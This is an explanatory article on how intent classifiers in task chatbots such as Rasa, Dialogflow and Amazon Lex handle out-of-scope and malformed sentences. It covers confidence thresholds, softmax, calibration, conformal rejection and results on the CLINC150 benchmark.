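# How Task Chatbots Handle Out-of-Scope and Malformed Sentences: Testing Intent Classifiers

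## How a task chatbot reads a sentence, and the ways it can misread one

A task chatbot is a program that helps people complete a fixed set of jobs through conversation, such as booking an appointment, ordering food or moving money between accounts. Companies and public bodies use task chatbots for customer support, online sales and public services. Developers usually build them on a ready-made platform, mainly the open-source Rasa, Google's Dialogflow or Amazon Lex. A general assistant such as ChatGPT instead runs on a large language model (LLM), which generates its own text, and will respond on almost any subject. Clerissi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots* that LLM-based chatbots still lack the control that reliable service requires in several fields.

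Each job a task chatbot can do is called an *intent*. When a user types or speaks a sentence, the *intent classifier* either matches it to an intent or finds no match. An *out-of-scope* sentence matches none of the intents. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, call such sentences inevitable, because most users do not know exactly what the chatbot can do. Users also misspell words, leave words out and phrase ordinary requests in ways that developers did not foresee.

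### One sentence through a bank chatbot

A small bank chatbot might have three intents: check balance, transfer money and report lost card. The first two can follow the sample bot in *Create a BankingBot with English and Spanish support*, Amazon's tutorial for its chatbot platform, Lex. For each intent, the developer writes a few example sentences, and the platform trains the classifier on them. The tutorial's examples for transfers include "I want to transfer funds" and "Need to make a transfer".

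When a user types "Can I transfer 200 to my savings?", the classifier gives each intent a *confidence score* between 0 and 1, such as 0.91 for transfer money, 0.34 for check balance and 0.05 for report lost card. The chatbot compares the highest score with a *confidence threshold*, the minimum score it needs to act on an intent. Here 0.91 is above the threshold, so the chatbot goes ahead with the transfer.

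A transfer needs an amount, a source account and a target account, which Lex calls *slots*. The sentence supplies the amount (200) and the target (savings), so the chatbot asks, "Which account would you like to transfer from?" Asking for missing information this way is called *slot filling*. After the user types "checking", the tutorial's bot repeats the details and asks for confirmation. A "no" cancels the transfer. After a "yes", the chatbot runs the intent's *action*, which can be as little as a line of text but in a working bank would be code that calls the bank's own systems. The chatbot then replies that the transfer is complete.

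Every step after the first depends on the classifier's choice. If check balance had scored highest, the chatbot would have taken "savings" as the account whose balance the user wanted, asked for a date of birth (the other slot in the tutorial's balance intent) and left the 200 unused.

Sometimes two intents score almost the same. AWS's *Build more effective conversations on Amazon Lex with confidence scores* describes a bank bot with separate balance intents for checking, savings and credit card accounts. When a customer asks "What's my balance?", the bot could choose the top intent if the scores were 0.95 and 0.65, but scores of 0.75 and 0.72 would be too close. The sample code collects every intent whose score is close to the top one and discards those for accounts the customer does not hold. If more than one is left, the bot asks which account the customer means.

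### What sends a sentence to fallback

*Fallback* is what the chatbot does when it finds no matching intent. It usually asks the user to rephrase or passes the conversation to a person. The platforms differ in what triggers fallback and how much of it the developer has to set up.

Rasa's *Fallback and Human Handoff*, the guide for version 3.x of the open-source edition, describes two tools. One is an extra intent called out_of_scope. The developer fills it with examples of user requests that the bot can't handle ("What is 2 + 2?"). The classifier learns it as one more category, and the bot replies to these requests with an apology. If the company may support a request later, Rasa suggests giving it its own intent, so that the bot can at least acknowledge a job application, for example.

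The other tool is a component called FallbackClassifier, which the developer must add to the bot's configuration. If every intent scores below the component's threshold, it returns the label nlu_fallback, and a rule written by the developer sets the reply. Rasa's sample configuration sets this threshold to 0.7, which is an example value and not a default. Rasa applies a default threshold of 0.4 later, when its models predict the bot's next action. If no prediction reaches 0.4, the bot asks the user to rephrase and drops the last message from its record of the conversation. A bot with only this later check has no threshold for classifying the sentence's intent.

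Rasa also offers a two-stage fallback. Suppose our bank's customer types "my card's gone walkabout" and the intent *report lost card* scores only 0.52. The bot asks whether the customer wants to report a lost card. If the customer says yes, the conversation continues as if the score had been high. If the customer says no, the bot asks them to rephrase, and if the new sentence also scores low, it asks for confirmation again. After a second no, the bot turns to a last resort, such as handing the conversation to a person.

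Dialogflow comes in two editions, ES and CX. Google Cloud's *Intent matching* explains that ES runs two algorithms at once, one using grammar rules and one using machine learning, and takes the better result. An intent matches if its score reaches the threshold. If none does, Dialogflow matches the sentence to the fallback intent, or to nothing if the developer hasn't defined one. An active *context*, a marker left by earlier turns, makes the intents tied to it more likely to match, so the same sentence can get a different result in the middle of a conversation than in a test that sends it alone.

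ES includes a fallback intent by default. Google Cloud's *Default intents* lists "I didn't get that. Can you say it again?" as one of the intent's stock replies. Developers can also add negative examples, which are phrases the bot should not match to any other intent. For CX, Google Cloud's *NluSettings* gives a default threshold of 0.3. Entering 0.0 also sets the threshold to 0.3 and does not switch the check off.

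Amazon Lex has a built-in fallback intent, which its V2 console (the current web interface) adds to every new bot. Developers cannot add example sentences to this intent, according to AWS's *How can I override the default error handling in Amazon Lex?*, so they have to create an ordinary intent to teach Lex what to reject. The confidence threshold has no single default. Developers who create a bot through the programming interface must set it themselves, as AWS's *CreateBotLocale* specifies. AWS gave the console default as 0.4 in a post on confidence scores, written when the older V1 console was in use.

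In an AWS example, three intents score 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50, and the threshold is 0.80. All three scores are below the threshold, so Lex puts the fallback intent first in its response and lists the three intents after it. At a threshold of 0.4, the intent with 0.70 would normally have come first.

Lex also goes to fallback when its confidence in the fallback intent exceeds its confidence in every other intent, according to AWS's *Guia do desenvolvedor do Amazon Lex V2* (2024), the Portuguese edition of the developer guide. This cause is harder to see because Lex does not display the fallback intent's score. It may explain the problem in *AWS Lex is not recognizing user intent*, a question a developer posted on AWS's help forum. The developer had built an insurance bot on V2 with default settings and a policy-change intent, whose one example sentence asked to remove a husband's name from the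 policy. The test sentence made the same request but first mentioned that the husband had died. The policy-change intent scored 0.78, well above the 0.4 that the developer took to be the default threshold, but the bot still went to fallback.

Developers cannot compare these thresholds across platforms. AWS's *nluIntentConfidence* describes the Lex score as relative and warns that it may change as the service improves. Rasa's *Confidence and Fallback Intents*, an older guide, cautions that the score is not a true probability that the prediction is correct. So a Dialogflow bot with a threshold of 0.3 is not necessarily laxer than a Rasa bot with a threshold of 0.7. Rasa advises developers to run the classifier on a test set and choose the cutoff by comparing the scores of its right and wrong predictions.

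### An LLM in the classifier's place

An LLM can do the classifier's job without any training on example sentences. The developer writes a prompt that lists the intents, each with a short description, and asks for the one that fits the user's sentence. The list needs an extra entry such as "fallback: none of the above", because a model that must name one of the intents has no way to reject a sentence. The developer can instead define each intent as a *tool*, a function the model can call, with the slots as its inputs. The model then picks the intent and fills the slots in one step, and fallback is another tool.

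Amazon Lex now offers this as an option called assisted NLU (natural language understanding). AWS's *Amazon Lex improves conversational accuracy with LLM-Assisted NLU* (2025) presented it as a remedy for problems such as spelling errors and long or complicated sentences. It is off by default (AWS, *NluImprovementSpecification*). According to AWS's *Improve intent classification and slot resolution in Lex V2 with assisted NLU*, the LLM uses only the intents that the developer has configured, and it runs in one of two modes. In Primary mode the LLM reads every sentence. In Fallback mode Lex's own classifier reads the sentence first, and the LLM reads it only if the classifier's score is below the threshold or the sentence would otherwise go to fallback.

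In Fallback mode, the LLM can correctly interpret a sentence that the first classifier wrongly rejected. It can't correct the error when the first classifier accepts an out-of-scope sentence with a high score, because the LLM isn't sent that sentence. It may also accept some out-of-scope sentences that the first classifier rightly rejected. Testers can tell whether Lex or Bedrock (Amazon's LLM service) interpreted a sentence by checking a field in Lex's response, documented in AWS's *Interpretation*.

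With an LLM, the wording of the intent list takes over much of the role of example sentences. AWS's *Resolve ambiguous user inputs with Intent Disambiguation* describes an add-on in which the LLM finds intents that could fit an ambiguous sentence and the bot offers them to the user, at most three by default. The LLM relies mainly on the intents' names and descriptions, so AWS advises developers to keep these clear and free of overlap.

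Developers can also have an LLM handle the sentences that the classifier rejects. AWS lets them replace the fallback intent with an LLM agent, a model that can carry out tasks on its own, which then receives every sentence that matches no other intent. The agent writes its own reply in place of a fixed apology, so a tester has to judge whatever it writes.

### Six kinds of input

Whichever component does the reading, the right behaviour depends on what kind of sentence comes in. For the three-intent bank chatbot the cases look like this:

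| Input class | Example | Right behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Clean in-scope | "What's the balance in my savings account?" | Check balance, account: savings |
| Reworded in-scope | "How much have I got left in savings?" | The same |
| Malformed but understandable | "wats teh balence in my savigns" | The same |
| Garbled beyond recovery | "my to was the and card for it" | Take no action; ask the user to rephrase |
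| Near out-of-scope | "What interest do I earn on my savings?" | Take no action; explain what the bot can do, or hand over to a person |
| Far out-of-scope | "Will it rain in Leeds tomorrow?" | Take no action; explain what the bot can do |

Whether a sentence is in scope depends on the chatbot as well as the sentence. "I need a new chequebook" is near out-of-scope here, but it would be in-scope for the bot in AWS's post on confidence scores, which has an intent for ordering cheques. A tester therefore needs the full list of intents before labelling any sentences, and has to redo some of the labels whenever the developer adds an intent.

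Near out-of-scope sentences are awkward because they share vocabulary with sentences the bot should accept. When AWS introduced fallback intents, it gave the example of a bot with two intents, one for revenue by region and one for revenue by quarter. A user asks how much the company spent last quarter. The question is on a similar subject and includes the word "quarter", but the bot has no intent for spending. Without a fallback intent, it would go through its clarification prompts and eventually hang up.

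Some malformed sentences come from speech recognition rather than careless typing. A voice bot turns speech into text before it looks for an intent, so transcription mistakes reach the classifier. Deciding when a sentence is too damaged to classify is a matter of judgement. A reasonable rule is that fallback is the right result if a person who knew the bot's three intents could not tell which one the user wanted.

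The bot should fall back for the last three rows of the table, but the same reply does not suit all three. "Could you rephrase?" helps someone whose sentence arrived garbled. It misleads someone who asked about interest rates, who may well rephrase the question and fail again. Rasa can reply differently to these two users because its out_of_scope intent and its low-score rule have separate replies. A bot that uses only a threshold sends both users the same message.

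### Five outcomes, and how to score them

A classifier's decision on a sentence has five possible outcomes, two correct and three wrong. The classifier is correct when it assigns an in-scope sentence to the *right intent*, or when it sends an out-of-scope sentence to fallback, which is a *correct rejection*. It makes a *wrong intent* error when it assigns an in-scope sentence to an intent that doesn't match it, as when "my card is missing" opens a transfer. It makes a *false rejection* when it sends an in-scope sentence to fallback, as with the widow's request to the insurance bot. It makes a *false acceptance* when it assigns an out-of-scope sentence to an intent. Larson and colleagues give the example of a personal-finance bot that takes an out-of-scope question for an in-scope one and gives an unrelated response.

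These outcomes concern only the intent. A bot that correctly opens a transfer but records 2,000 instead of 200 has still chosen the right intent, so a test that checks only the intent will pass it.

Suppose a tester sends the bank chatbot 140 sentences, 100 of them in-scope and 40 out-of-scope, and counts the results. (The numbers are invented for the arithmetic.)

| Sentences sent | Right intent | Some other intent | Fallback |
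|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in-scope | 86 (right intent) | 4 (wrong intent) | 10 (false rejection) |
| 40 out-of-scope | not possible | 16 (false acceptance) | 24 (correct rejection) |

*In-scope accuracy* is the share of in-scope sentences that reach the right intent, here 86 / 100, or 86%. Wrong intents and false rejections both lower it. *Out-of-scope recall* is the share of out-of-scope sentences that the classifier rejects, here 24 / 40, or 60%. Describing a classifier requires both figures, because a bot that sent every sentence to fallback would have perfect out-of-scope recall and an in-scope accuracy of zero.

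*Out-of-scope precision* starts from the rejections and asks how many of them were deserved. The bot rejected 34 sentences, 24 of them rightly, so precision is 24 / 34, or 71%. *F1* combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.71 × 0.60 / (0.71 + 0.60) ≈ 0.65

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier with high recall but very low precision therefore gets a low F1. Researchers can also compute an F1 for each intent and average them to get the *macro-F1*.

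Larson and colleagues report recall for out-of-scope sentences but not precision. They reason that a false acceptance gives the user a completely wrong response, whereas a false rejection only prompts the user to try again or tells them what the system covers. This is more persuasive for a single sentence than for a whole day's traffic, in which out-of-scope sentences may be a small minority. If the same bot, with the same error rates, receives 950 in-scope sentences and 50 out-of-scope ones, it falsely accepts 20 and falsely rejects 95. Recall is still 60%, but precision drops from 71% to 24% because most of the sentences the bot rejects are now in scope. Whether 20 wrong responses are worse than 95 needless rejections depends on what the wrong responses do. In the tutorial's bot, the user must still confirm a mistaken transfer before it goes through.

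Precision and F1 therefore depend on the mix of sentences in the test, so they are not comparable across tests with different mixes. In-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall do not depend on the proportion of out-of-scope sentences, but they do depend on how hard the sentences are. For example, the same classifier can have very different out-of-scope recall on forty questions about the weather than on forty about interest rates.

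Raising the threshold turns some false acceptances into correct rejections, but it also turns some correctly identified intents into false rejections. The trade-off is smaller when the scores of in-scope and out-of-scope sentences are further apart. If interest-rate questions score as high as balance questions, no threshold will separate them.

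## Theory: why classifiers accept sentences they should reject

A classifier first gives each intent a raw score, which can be any number, positive or negative. Most classifiers then turn the raw scores into confidence scores with a formula called *softmax*. For a chatbot with K intents and raw scores z1 to zK, the confidence in the first intent is

confidence(1) = exp(z1) / (exp(z1) + exp(z2) + ... + exp(zK))

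and the other intents follow the same pattern. Here exp(z) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the confidences add up to 1.

### No room for "none of these"

Suppose a customer asks the three-intent bank chatbot, "Can I move my mortgage to your bank?" The bot has no intent for mortgages, so it should fall back. But the sentence looks a little like the examples for transfers, and the classifier might produce these raw scores (invented for the arithmetic):

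| Intent | Raw score z | exp(z) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer money | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.83 |
| Check balance | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Report lost card | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Total | | 8.86 | 1 (before rounding) |

The formula divides all of the confidence among the three intents and leaves none for "none of these". The bot receives a confidence of 0.83 for a transfer.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the raw scores. If every raw score were 10 lower (−8.0, −9.9 and −11.0), the confidences would be the same, because they depend only on the differences between raw scores. A sentence that fits all three intents badly can therefore get the same 0.83 as one that fits transfers well. A three-intent bot with softmax scores and a threshold of 0.3 would never fall back, because three numbers that add up to 1 cannot all be below a third.

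The formula relies on the closed set assumption, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines as the assumption that the data contain a fixed set of classes and no others exist. A model trained on cats and dogs assumes that every input is a cat or a dog. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) makes this assumption explicit by writing softmax as a conditional probability. The 0.83 is the probability that the customer wants a transfer *given that* the customer wants one of the three things on offer. To get the plain probability of a transfer, the bot would have to multiply 0.83 by the chance that the sentence is in scope, which an ordinary classifier does not estimate. If that chance were 30%, the answer would be 0.25.

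Training does not correct this. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes softmax as dividing the whole space of possible inputs among the known classes, which leads to overconfident errors on new classes. The border between the transfer and lost-card intents extends beyond the example sentences, so a sentence unlike any of them still falls on one side. If it falls far from the border, the classifier's confidence will be high.

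### Setting the threshold from costs

A threshold is the usual defence, and there is a standard way to derive one. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for deciding when a recognition system should decline to answer. For a chatbot it works like this. Let p be the probability that the top intent is right, W the cost of a wrong action and F the cost of a fallback, and let a right action cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, while falling back costs F. Acting is cheaper when

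(1 − p) × W < F, which rearranges to p > 1 − F/W

If a wrong action is five times as bad as a fallback, the threshold is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. If it is twice as bad, the threshold is 0.5, and if it is twenty times as bad, 0.95. The harm can differ by intent. Reading out a balance that nobody asked for wastes a moment, but starting a transfer could move money, so a developer who follows the rule would set a higher threshold for transfers.

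The mortgage question scores 0.83, which passes a threshold of 0.8. Based on that score, acting should be about as bad as 0.8 fallbacks on average, slightly better than falling back. But the customer has no use for a transfer, so acting is as bad as 5 fallbacks.

Chow's rule can tolerate imprecise probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that once p is known to exceed 0.8, it makes no difference whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. But errors matter when they move a score across the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

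The same arithmetic applies when a bot can also ask for confirmation. Suppose a confirmation question carries a penalty of 0.4, compared with 1 for a fallback and 5 for a wrong action, and a "no" leads to a fallback as well. The policy with the lowest expected penalty is then to act when confidence is above 0.9, ask between 0.4 and 0.9, and fall back below 0.4. Rasa's two-stage fallback works similarly. The bot would now answer the mortgage question with "Do you want to transfer money?" The confidence score would still be wrong, but the customer's "no" would bring the total penalty to 1.4 instead of 5.

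Chow's rule assumes that p is the true probability, and that every sentence belongs to one of the known intents. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, worked out the best rule without the second assumption. In simplified form, the bot should reject a sentence when

a × (1 − top confidence) + b × (out-of-scope density / in-scope density) > c

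The densities measure how common such a sentence is in out-of-scope and in-scope traffic, and a, b and c depend on the costs and the mix of traffic. When out-of-scope sentences don't count, b = 0 and the formula reduces to Chow's rule. Otherwise, it may be best to reject a sentence even if its top confidence is close to 1.

The confidence score cannot replace the missing term. For example, one sentence might be certainly in scope, with an 83% chance of being a transfer request, while another has a 70% chance of matching no intent, a 25% chance of being a transfer request, and a 5% chance of being one of the other two intents. A classifier that had learned the in-scope probabilities perfectly would give both a top confidence of 0.83, because 0.25 / 0.30 = 0.83, so no threshold could accept one and reject the other. Narasimhan and colleagues prove more generally that for any threshold a developer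 picks, there are true probabilities for which its decisions disagree with the best rule's. This is a worst-case result, so only experiments can show how often real sentences behave this way.

### Calibration

Chow's other assumption, that a confidence of 0.83 means an 83% chance of being right, is easier to check. A classifier that meets it is *calibrated*, and the usual measure of miscalibration is *expected calibration error*. The tester groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a bot makes 100 predictions at about 0.9 and gets 75 right, and another 100 at about 0.6 and gets 55 right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the error is 0.10. If the developer sets a threshold of 0.8, the bot acts only on the first 100 predictions. The developer would expect about 10 of those actions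 to be wrong, but 25 would be.

Developers can often repair this after training. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists several methods, including *temperature scaling*, which divides every raw score by the same number before applying softmax. Dividing the mortgage question's scores by 2 lowers its top confidence from 0.83 to 0.62, and the bot falls back. But an in-scope sentence with the same three raw scores also drops to 0.62. Temperature scaling brings the classifier's confidence closer to its actual accuracy on average, but it can't distinguish these two sentences.

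Good calibration on in-scope sentences does not carry over to traffic that includes out-of-scope ones. Suppose 100 in-scope sentences score 0.9 and the bot classifies 90 of them correctly. If 20 out-of-scope sentences also score 0.9, its accuracy at that score falls to 90 out of 120, or 75%.

Khojah, Berman and Larsson (2022), in *Evaluating N-best Calibration of Natural Language Understanding for Dialogue Systems*, compared the confidence scores of five intent classifiers: IBM's Watson Assistant, Microsoft's LUIS, the open-source Snips, and two configurations of Rasa, Sklearn and DIET. They used 14,962 sentences covering ten intents, trained each classifier on two thirds of them and tested it on the rest, and repeated this with ten random splits. Watson had the highest accuracy, 92.3%, and Rasa-Sklearn the lowest, 87.3%. Rasa-Sklearn was the best calibrated and Snips the worst. The researchers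 concluded that developers face a trade-off between calibration and accuracy.

The evidence for that trade-off is thin. Khojah and colleagues measured calibration as the rank correlation between confidence and correctness, which shows whether higher scores go with more correct answers but not whether answers scored 0.7 are right 70% of the time. All five systems scored between 0.507 and 0.510, close to the measure's practical ceiling. Each system ranked ten intents per sentence, only one of them correct, so the correlation couldn't go much above 0.52 unless many scores tied. The reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against confidence, show clearer differences between the systems. LUIS was overconfident, Snips was underconfident, and Rasa-Sklearn came closest to the ideal line. The study also provides no direct evidence about rejection, because the researchers removed the out-of-scope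 class from the rankings to make the systems comparable.

Calibration varies much more among LLMs. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 small and mid-sized LLMs on 500 requests to a voice assistant. Among the models with more than 50% accuracy, the lowest calibration error was 0.066. The worst of all 41 had an error of 0.768, which makes its scores useless for a threshold. Tuning a model to follow instructions made calibration worse in five of eight comparisons and better in three, so developers have to check each model. Ganesh and colleagues approximated confidence with the probability of the generated text and did not test any thresholds.

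Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) report in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* that LLMs tend to be overconfident. They trained a small add-on model that corrects an LLM's confidence based on how well the LLM predicts the labelled examples in its own prompt. On voice-assistant requests, this cut calibration error from 0.212 to 0.049 for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and from 0.107 to 0.045 for Qwen-3.5-9B. Choosing prompt examples that resembled the user's sentence also halved Phi-4-mini's error before any correction. These gains are for sentences that belong to one of the listed labels.

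### Ways to reject

**An extra class.** The direct remedy is to add a class for "none of these" to the softmax, as Rasa does with its out_of_scope intent. If the mortgage question had a raw score of 3.0 for that class, out_of_scope would get 0.69 and transfers would fall from 0.83 to 0.26. But the class can only learn from the out-of-scope sentences the developer thought of, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* notes that the set of unknown classes is unbounded. A class trained on weather and football questions may do little to catch questions about mortgages. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, argue that the extra class also becomes less effective as a bot gains intents, because it then overlaps with more of them.

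An LLM can be given an out-of-scope class without out-of-scope examples. In *Navigating the Unknown*, Sali and Toraman (2025) gave GPT-4o a fallback tool alongside the intent tools and had it choose among them based on the intents' names, either alone or with in-scope example sentences.

**A threshold** needs no out-of-scope examples and almost no computing, and it works with any classifier that reports scores, but it has the weaknesses already described. Some systems avoid part of the problem by scoring each intent separately, as Watson did in the 2022 comparison. Separate scores need not add up to 1, so all of them can be low. For raw scores of −8.0, −9.9 and −11.0, the usual formula for a separate score, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), gives values below 0.001, while softmax gives the highest one 0.83.

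**Distance from the training examples.** A bot can also ask how much a sentence resembles anything in its training data, which is closer to the term missing from Chow's rule. Xu and colleagues use a small language model to turn each sentence into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar sentences lie close together. They split each intent's examples into two clusters and draw a boundary around each, with

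radius = average distance to the centre + λ × standard deviation of those distances

If the average distance is 4, the standard deviation is 1 and λ = 1, the radius is 5. A sentence at a distance of 4.5 is within the radius and goes on to the classifier. A sentence at 6 goes to fallback unless it lies inside another cluster. Using two clusters per intent allows for customers who ask for the same thing in quite different ways.

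λ acts as a threshold. Xu and colleagues set it to 0.5 for one dataset and 1 for two others. If the distances follow a bell curve, a λ of 0.5 leaves about three in ten of a cluster's own training examples outside its boundary, although some of them may fall inside a neighbouring cluster's boundary.

A sentence can lie among the training examples and still be ambiguous between two intents, so distance does not replace confidence. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore combine the two scores. One version of their method needs only in-scope data, and another also learns from a mixed sample of real traffic. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, instead use an LLM's internal features to detect unfamiliar input. They record which features usually follow one another from layer to layer when the model processes in-scope text, then score how far a new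 input departs from that pattern. They found near out-of-scope text much harder to detect than far out-of-scope text, because it shares its surface form with the in-scope text.

A classifier that needs little compute can handle most sentences and pass the doubtful ones to an LLM. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, whose classifier handles tens of thousands of user interactions a day. If a sentence is too far from the training data, the LLM receives descriptions of the classifier's top three intents and either picks one or answers "out of scope". Zaera and colleagues trained the LLM without any out-of-scope sentences by showing it each training sentence twice, once with the classifier's top three intents and the correct label, and once with three wrong intents and the label "out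 of scope".

As in Lex's Fallback mode, some false acceptances never reach the LLM. Here, they are out-of-scope questions that resemble the training data. A lower routing threshold sends more sentences to the LLM but costs more.

Sali and Toraman use GPT-4o to check every intent their classifier predicts. GPT-4o sees examples of the predicted intent and confirms or rejects it. This can catch a false acceptance even when the classifier is confident. But GPT-4o cannot choose a different intent, so when the classifier picks the wrong intent for an in-scope sentence, the check can at best turn that error into a false rejection. A more sceptical prompt caught more out-of-scope sentences but wrongly rejected more in-scope ones.

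### Conformal rejection

All these methods leave the developer to choose a cutoff. *Conformal* methods set it from held-out data and give a statistical guarantee. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies them to LLM services that should turn away unsupported requests before generating a reply. Its main score comes from a small classifier that reads one of the LLM's internal layers. Li and colleagues train the classifier on in-scope sentences and a sample of out-of-scope ones, and a higher score means a sentence looks more like the out-of-scope ones.

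Suppose a developer will accept 5% false rejections and has 99 in-scope sentences that were not used in training. The bot scores all 99, and the 95th-lowest score becomes the cutoff. Any new sentence that scores higher goes to fallback. If a new in-scope sentence comes from the same traffic as the 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five, above the cutoff. This holds even if the score is uncalibrated or poor at detecting out-of-scope sentences. Li and colleagues state a slightly looser bound of 5% plus 1/(M + 1) for M held-out sentences, which is 6% with 99 sentences and 5.1% with 999.

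The guarantee holds only if the developer fixes the score before looking at the held-out sentences and future in-scope traffic is *exchangeable* with those sentences, which roughly means that both come from the same source and their order carries no information. Li and colleagues warn that real traffic may change over time or in response to the bot's routing. The bound is also an average over all in-scope traffic and over possible held-out sets, so the bot may still often reject valid requests for a particular intent, and the overall rate can miss the target when the held-out set is small. With a 5% target, the measured rate of false rejections on five datasets ranged from 1.1% to 8.6%.

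The method gives no guarantee for out-of-scope sentences. With Li and colleagues' main score, it rejected 94% of out-of-scope sentences in one test on Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank. In another, with 38 of the bank's intents in scope and 39 out of scope, it rejected 4%, no more than the share of in-scope sentences it was allowed to reject by mistake. How many out-of-scope sentences the method rejects depends on the score and on whether the out-of-scope sentences used in development resemble the ones that later arrive.

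Conformal methods can also test each intent separately and keep every one that the held-out data do not rule out. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of rejection by how many intents remain. If none remain, the input is probably new, and a chatbot could give its fallback response. If two remain, the input is ambiguous, and the chatbot could ask "Which of these did you mean?"

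### New wording and new meaning

Classifier researchers distinguish two ways a sentence can differ from the training data. Sali and Toraman describe *semantic shift*, where the user wants something outside the known intents, and *covariate shift*, where the user expresses a known intent in an unfamiliar way. The chatbot should reject the first kind of sentence and accept the second. But distance and confidence scores mostly show that a sentence is unfamiliar, not which kind of shift occurred.

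An out-of-scope sentence can even score higher than a misspelled in-scope one. "What interest do I earn on my savings?" is out of scope, but it is correctly spelled and shares most of its words with an ordinary balance request. "wats teh balence in my savigns" is a balance request, but it shares hardly any of those words, at least for a classifier that works with whole words. Suppose the interest question scores 0.83 for check balance and the misspelled request scores 0.60. No threshold can then accept the misspelled request and reject the interest question. A threshold of 0.5 accepts both, 0.9 rejects both, and 0.7 accepts only the interest question.

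Li and colleagues showed the effect on a larger scale. They had an LLM reword 500 in-scope banking questions without changing their intent. A distance score with a conformal cutoff and a 5% target then rejected practically 100% of the reworded questions, but only 18% of the questions with out-of-scope banking intents. The conformal guarantee did not apply, because the cutoff came from questions in their original wording and the reworded ones were not exchangeable with them. LLM rewrites may also share a style that real customers' rewordings don't, so the rejection rate for the reworded questions is probably an extreme case.

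Adding misspelled and reworded sentences to the held-out set would restore the guarantee for that mix of traffic, but only by raising the cutoff, which would let more out-of-scope sentences under it. Adding them to the training examples is more promising because it can bring unusual wordings closer to the right intent, changing the order of the scores as well as the cutoff. An LLM check or a confirmation question can also help, since each adds information beyond the score. For example, if the chatbot asks "Do you want to check your balance?", the customer who typed "balence" will say yes and the one asking about interest will say no.

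## Benchmark experiments with out-of-scope sentences

Researchers have mostly used one dataset, CLINC150, to measure how often classifiers accept sentences they should reject. Larson and colleagues built it in 2019 at the chatbot company Clinc. The earlier public datasets they reviewed contained almost no sentences that a classifier should reject, so a classifier could score well on them without rejecting anything.

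### Building CLINC150

Larson and colleagues asked crowd workers (people who do small online tasks, here paid $0.20 per task) to write questions and commands for an artificial assistant on a given subject, such as banking or travel. They sorted the results by hand into 150 intents. In further tasks, workers rephrased sentences or wrote what they would say in a described situation, until each intent had 150 sentences, for a total of 22,500 in-scope sentences. They used 100 of each intent's sentences for training, 20 for validation (choosing settings such as thresholds) and 30 for testing.

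The 1,200 out-of-scope sentences came from two sources. Some were sentences that workers had written for one of the 150 intents but that fitted none of them. For the rest, the researchers gave workers topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, and kept at most four sentences per prompt. Because the 150 intents cover so many topics, only about 69% of the sentences written for these prompts were out of scope, and someone who knew all the intents had to check each sentence. Typical out-of-scope sentences are "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom". The researchers set aside 1,000 of the 1,200 for testing.

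They also put all of each worker's in-scope sentences in the same part of the dataset, so that the test set would not contain near-copies of training sentences.

### The first results

Larson and colleagues tested seven classifiers, including Dialogflow, Rasa and BERT, a language model that they trained further (*fine-tuned*) on CLINC150. The table gives results for two ways of rejecting sentences, an extra out-of-scope class and a confidence threshold. The last two rows are for a version of the dataset with 250 out-of-scope training sentences instead of 100.

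| Classifier and method | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogflow, extra class | 91.7% | 14.0% |
| Dialogflow, threshold | 90.8% | 26.7% |
| Rasa, extra class | 91.5% | 45.3% |
| Rasa, threshold | 90.9% | 31.2% |
| BERT, extra class | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| BERT, threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Rasa, extra class, more out-of-scope training | 90.9% | 66.0% |
| BERT, extra class, more out-of-scope training | 96.7% | 59.2% |

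BERT classified about 96% of in-scope sentences correctly under nearly every condition, but it accepted four to six of every ten out-of-scope sentences. In-scope accuracy was also a poor predictor of how many out-of-scope sentences a system rejected. Dialogflow and Rasa with an extra class had almost the same in-scope accuracy, but Rasa rejected three times as many out-of-scope sentences.

Adding more out-of-scope training data helped most, but the balance between in-scope and out-of-scope data also mattered. When the researchers halved the in-scope training data and kept the out-of-scope data unchanged, Rasa's recall with an extra class for out-of-scope sentences rose from 45.3% to 55.0%.

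Results with thresholds were erratic. Rasa's recall with a threshold was 31.2% on the full dataset, 1.0% with half the in-scope training data and 0.0% when some intents had far fewer examples than others. The researchers chose the threshold that scored best on the validation sentences, 3,000 of which were in scope and only 100 out of scope. A threshold that rejected almost nothing would have lost little accuracy on that set, which may be why some of the chosen thresholds caught almost no out-of-scope sentences.

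A third method, in which one classifier first decides whether the sentence is in scope and another then picks the intent, did no better. BERT's recall with this method was at most 46.5%, even with the larger set of out-of-scope training sentences.

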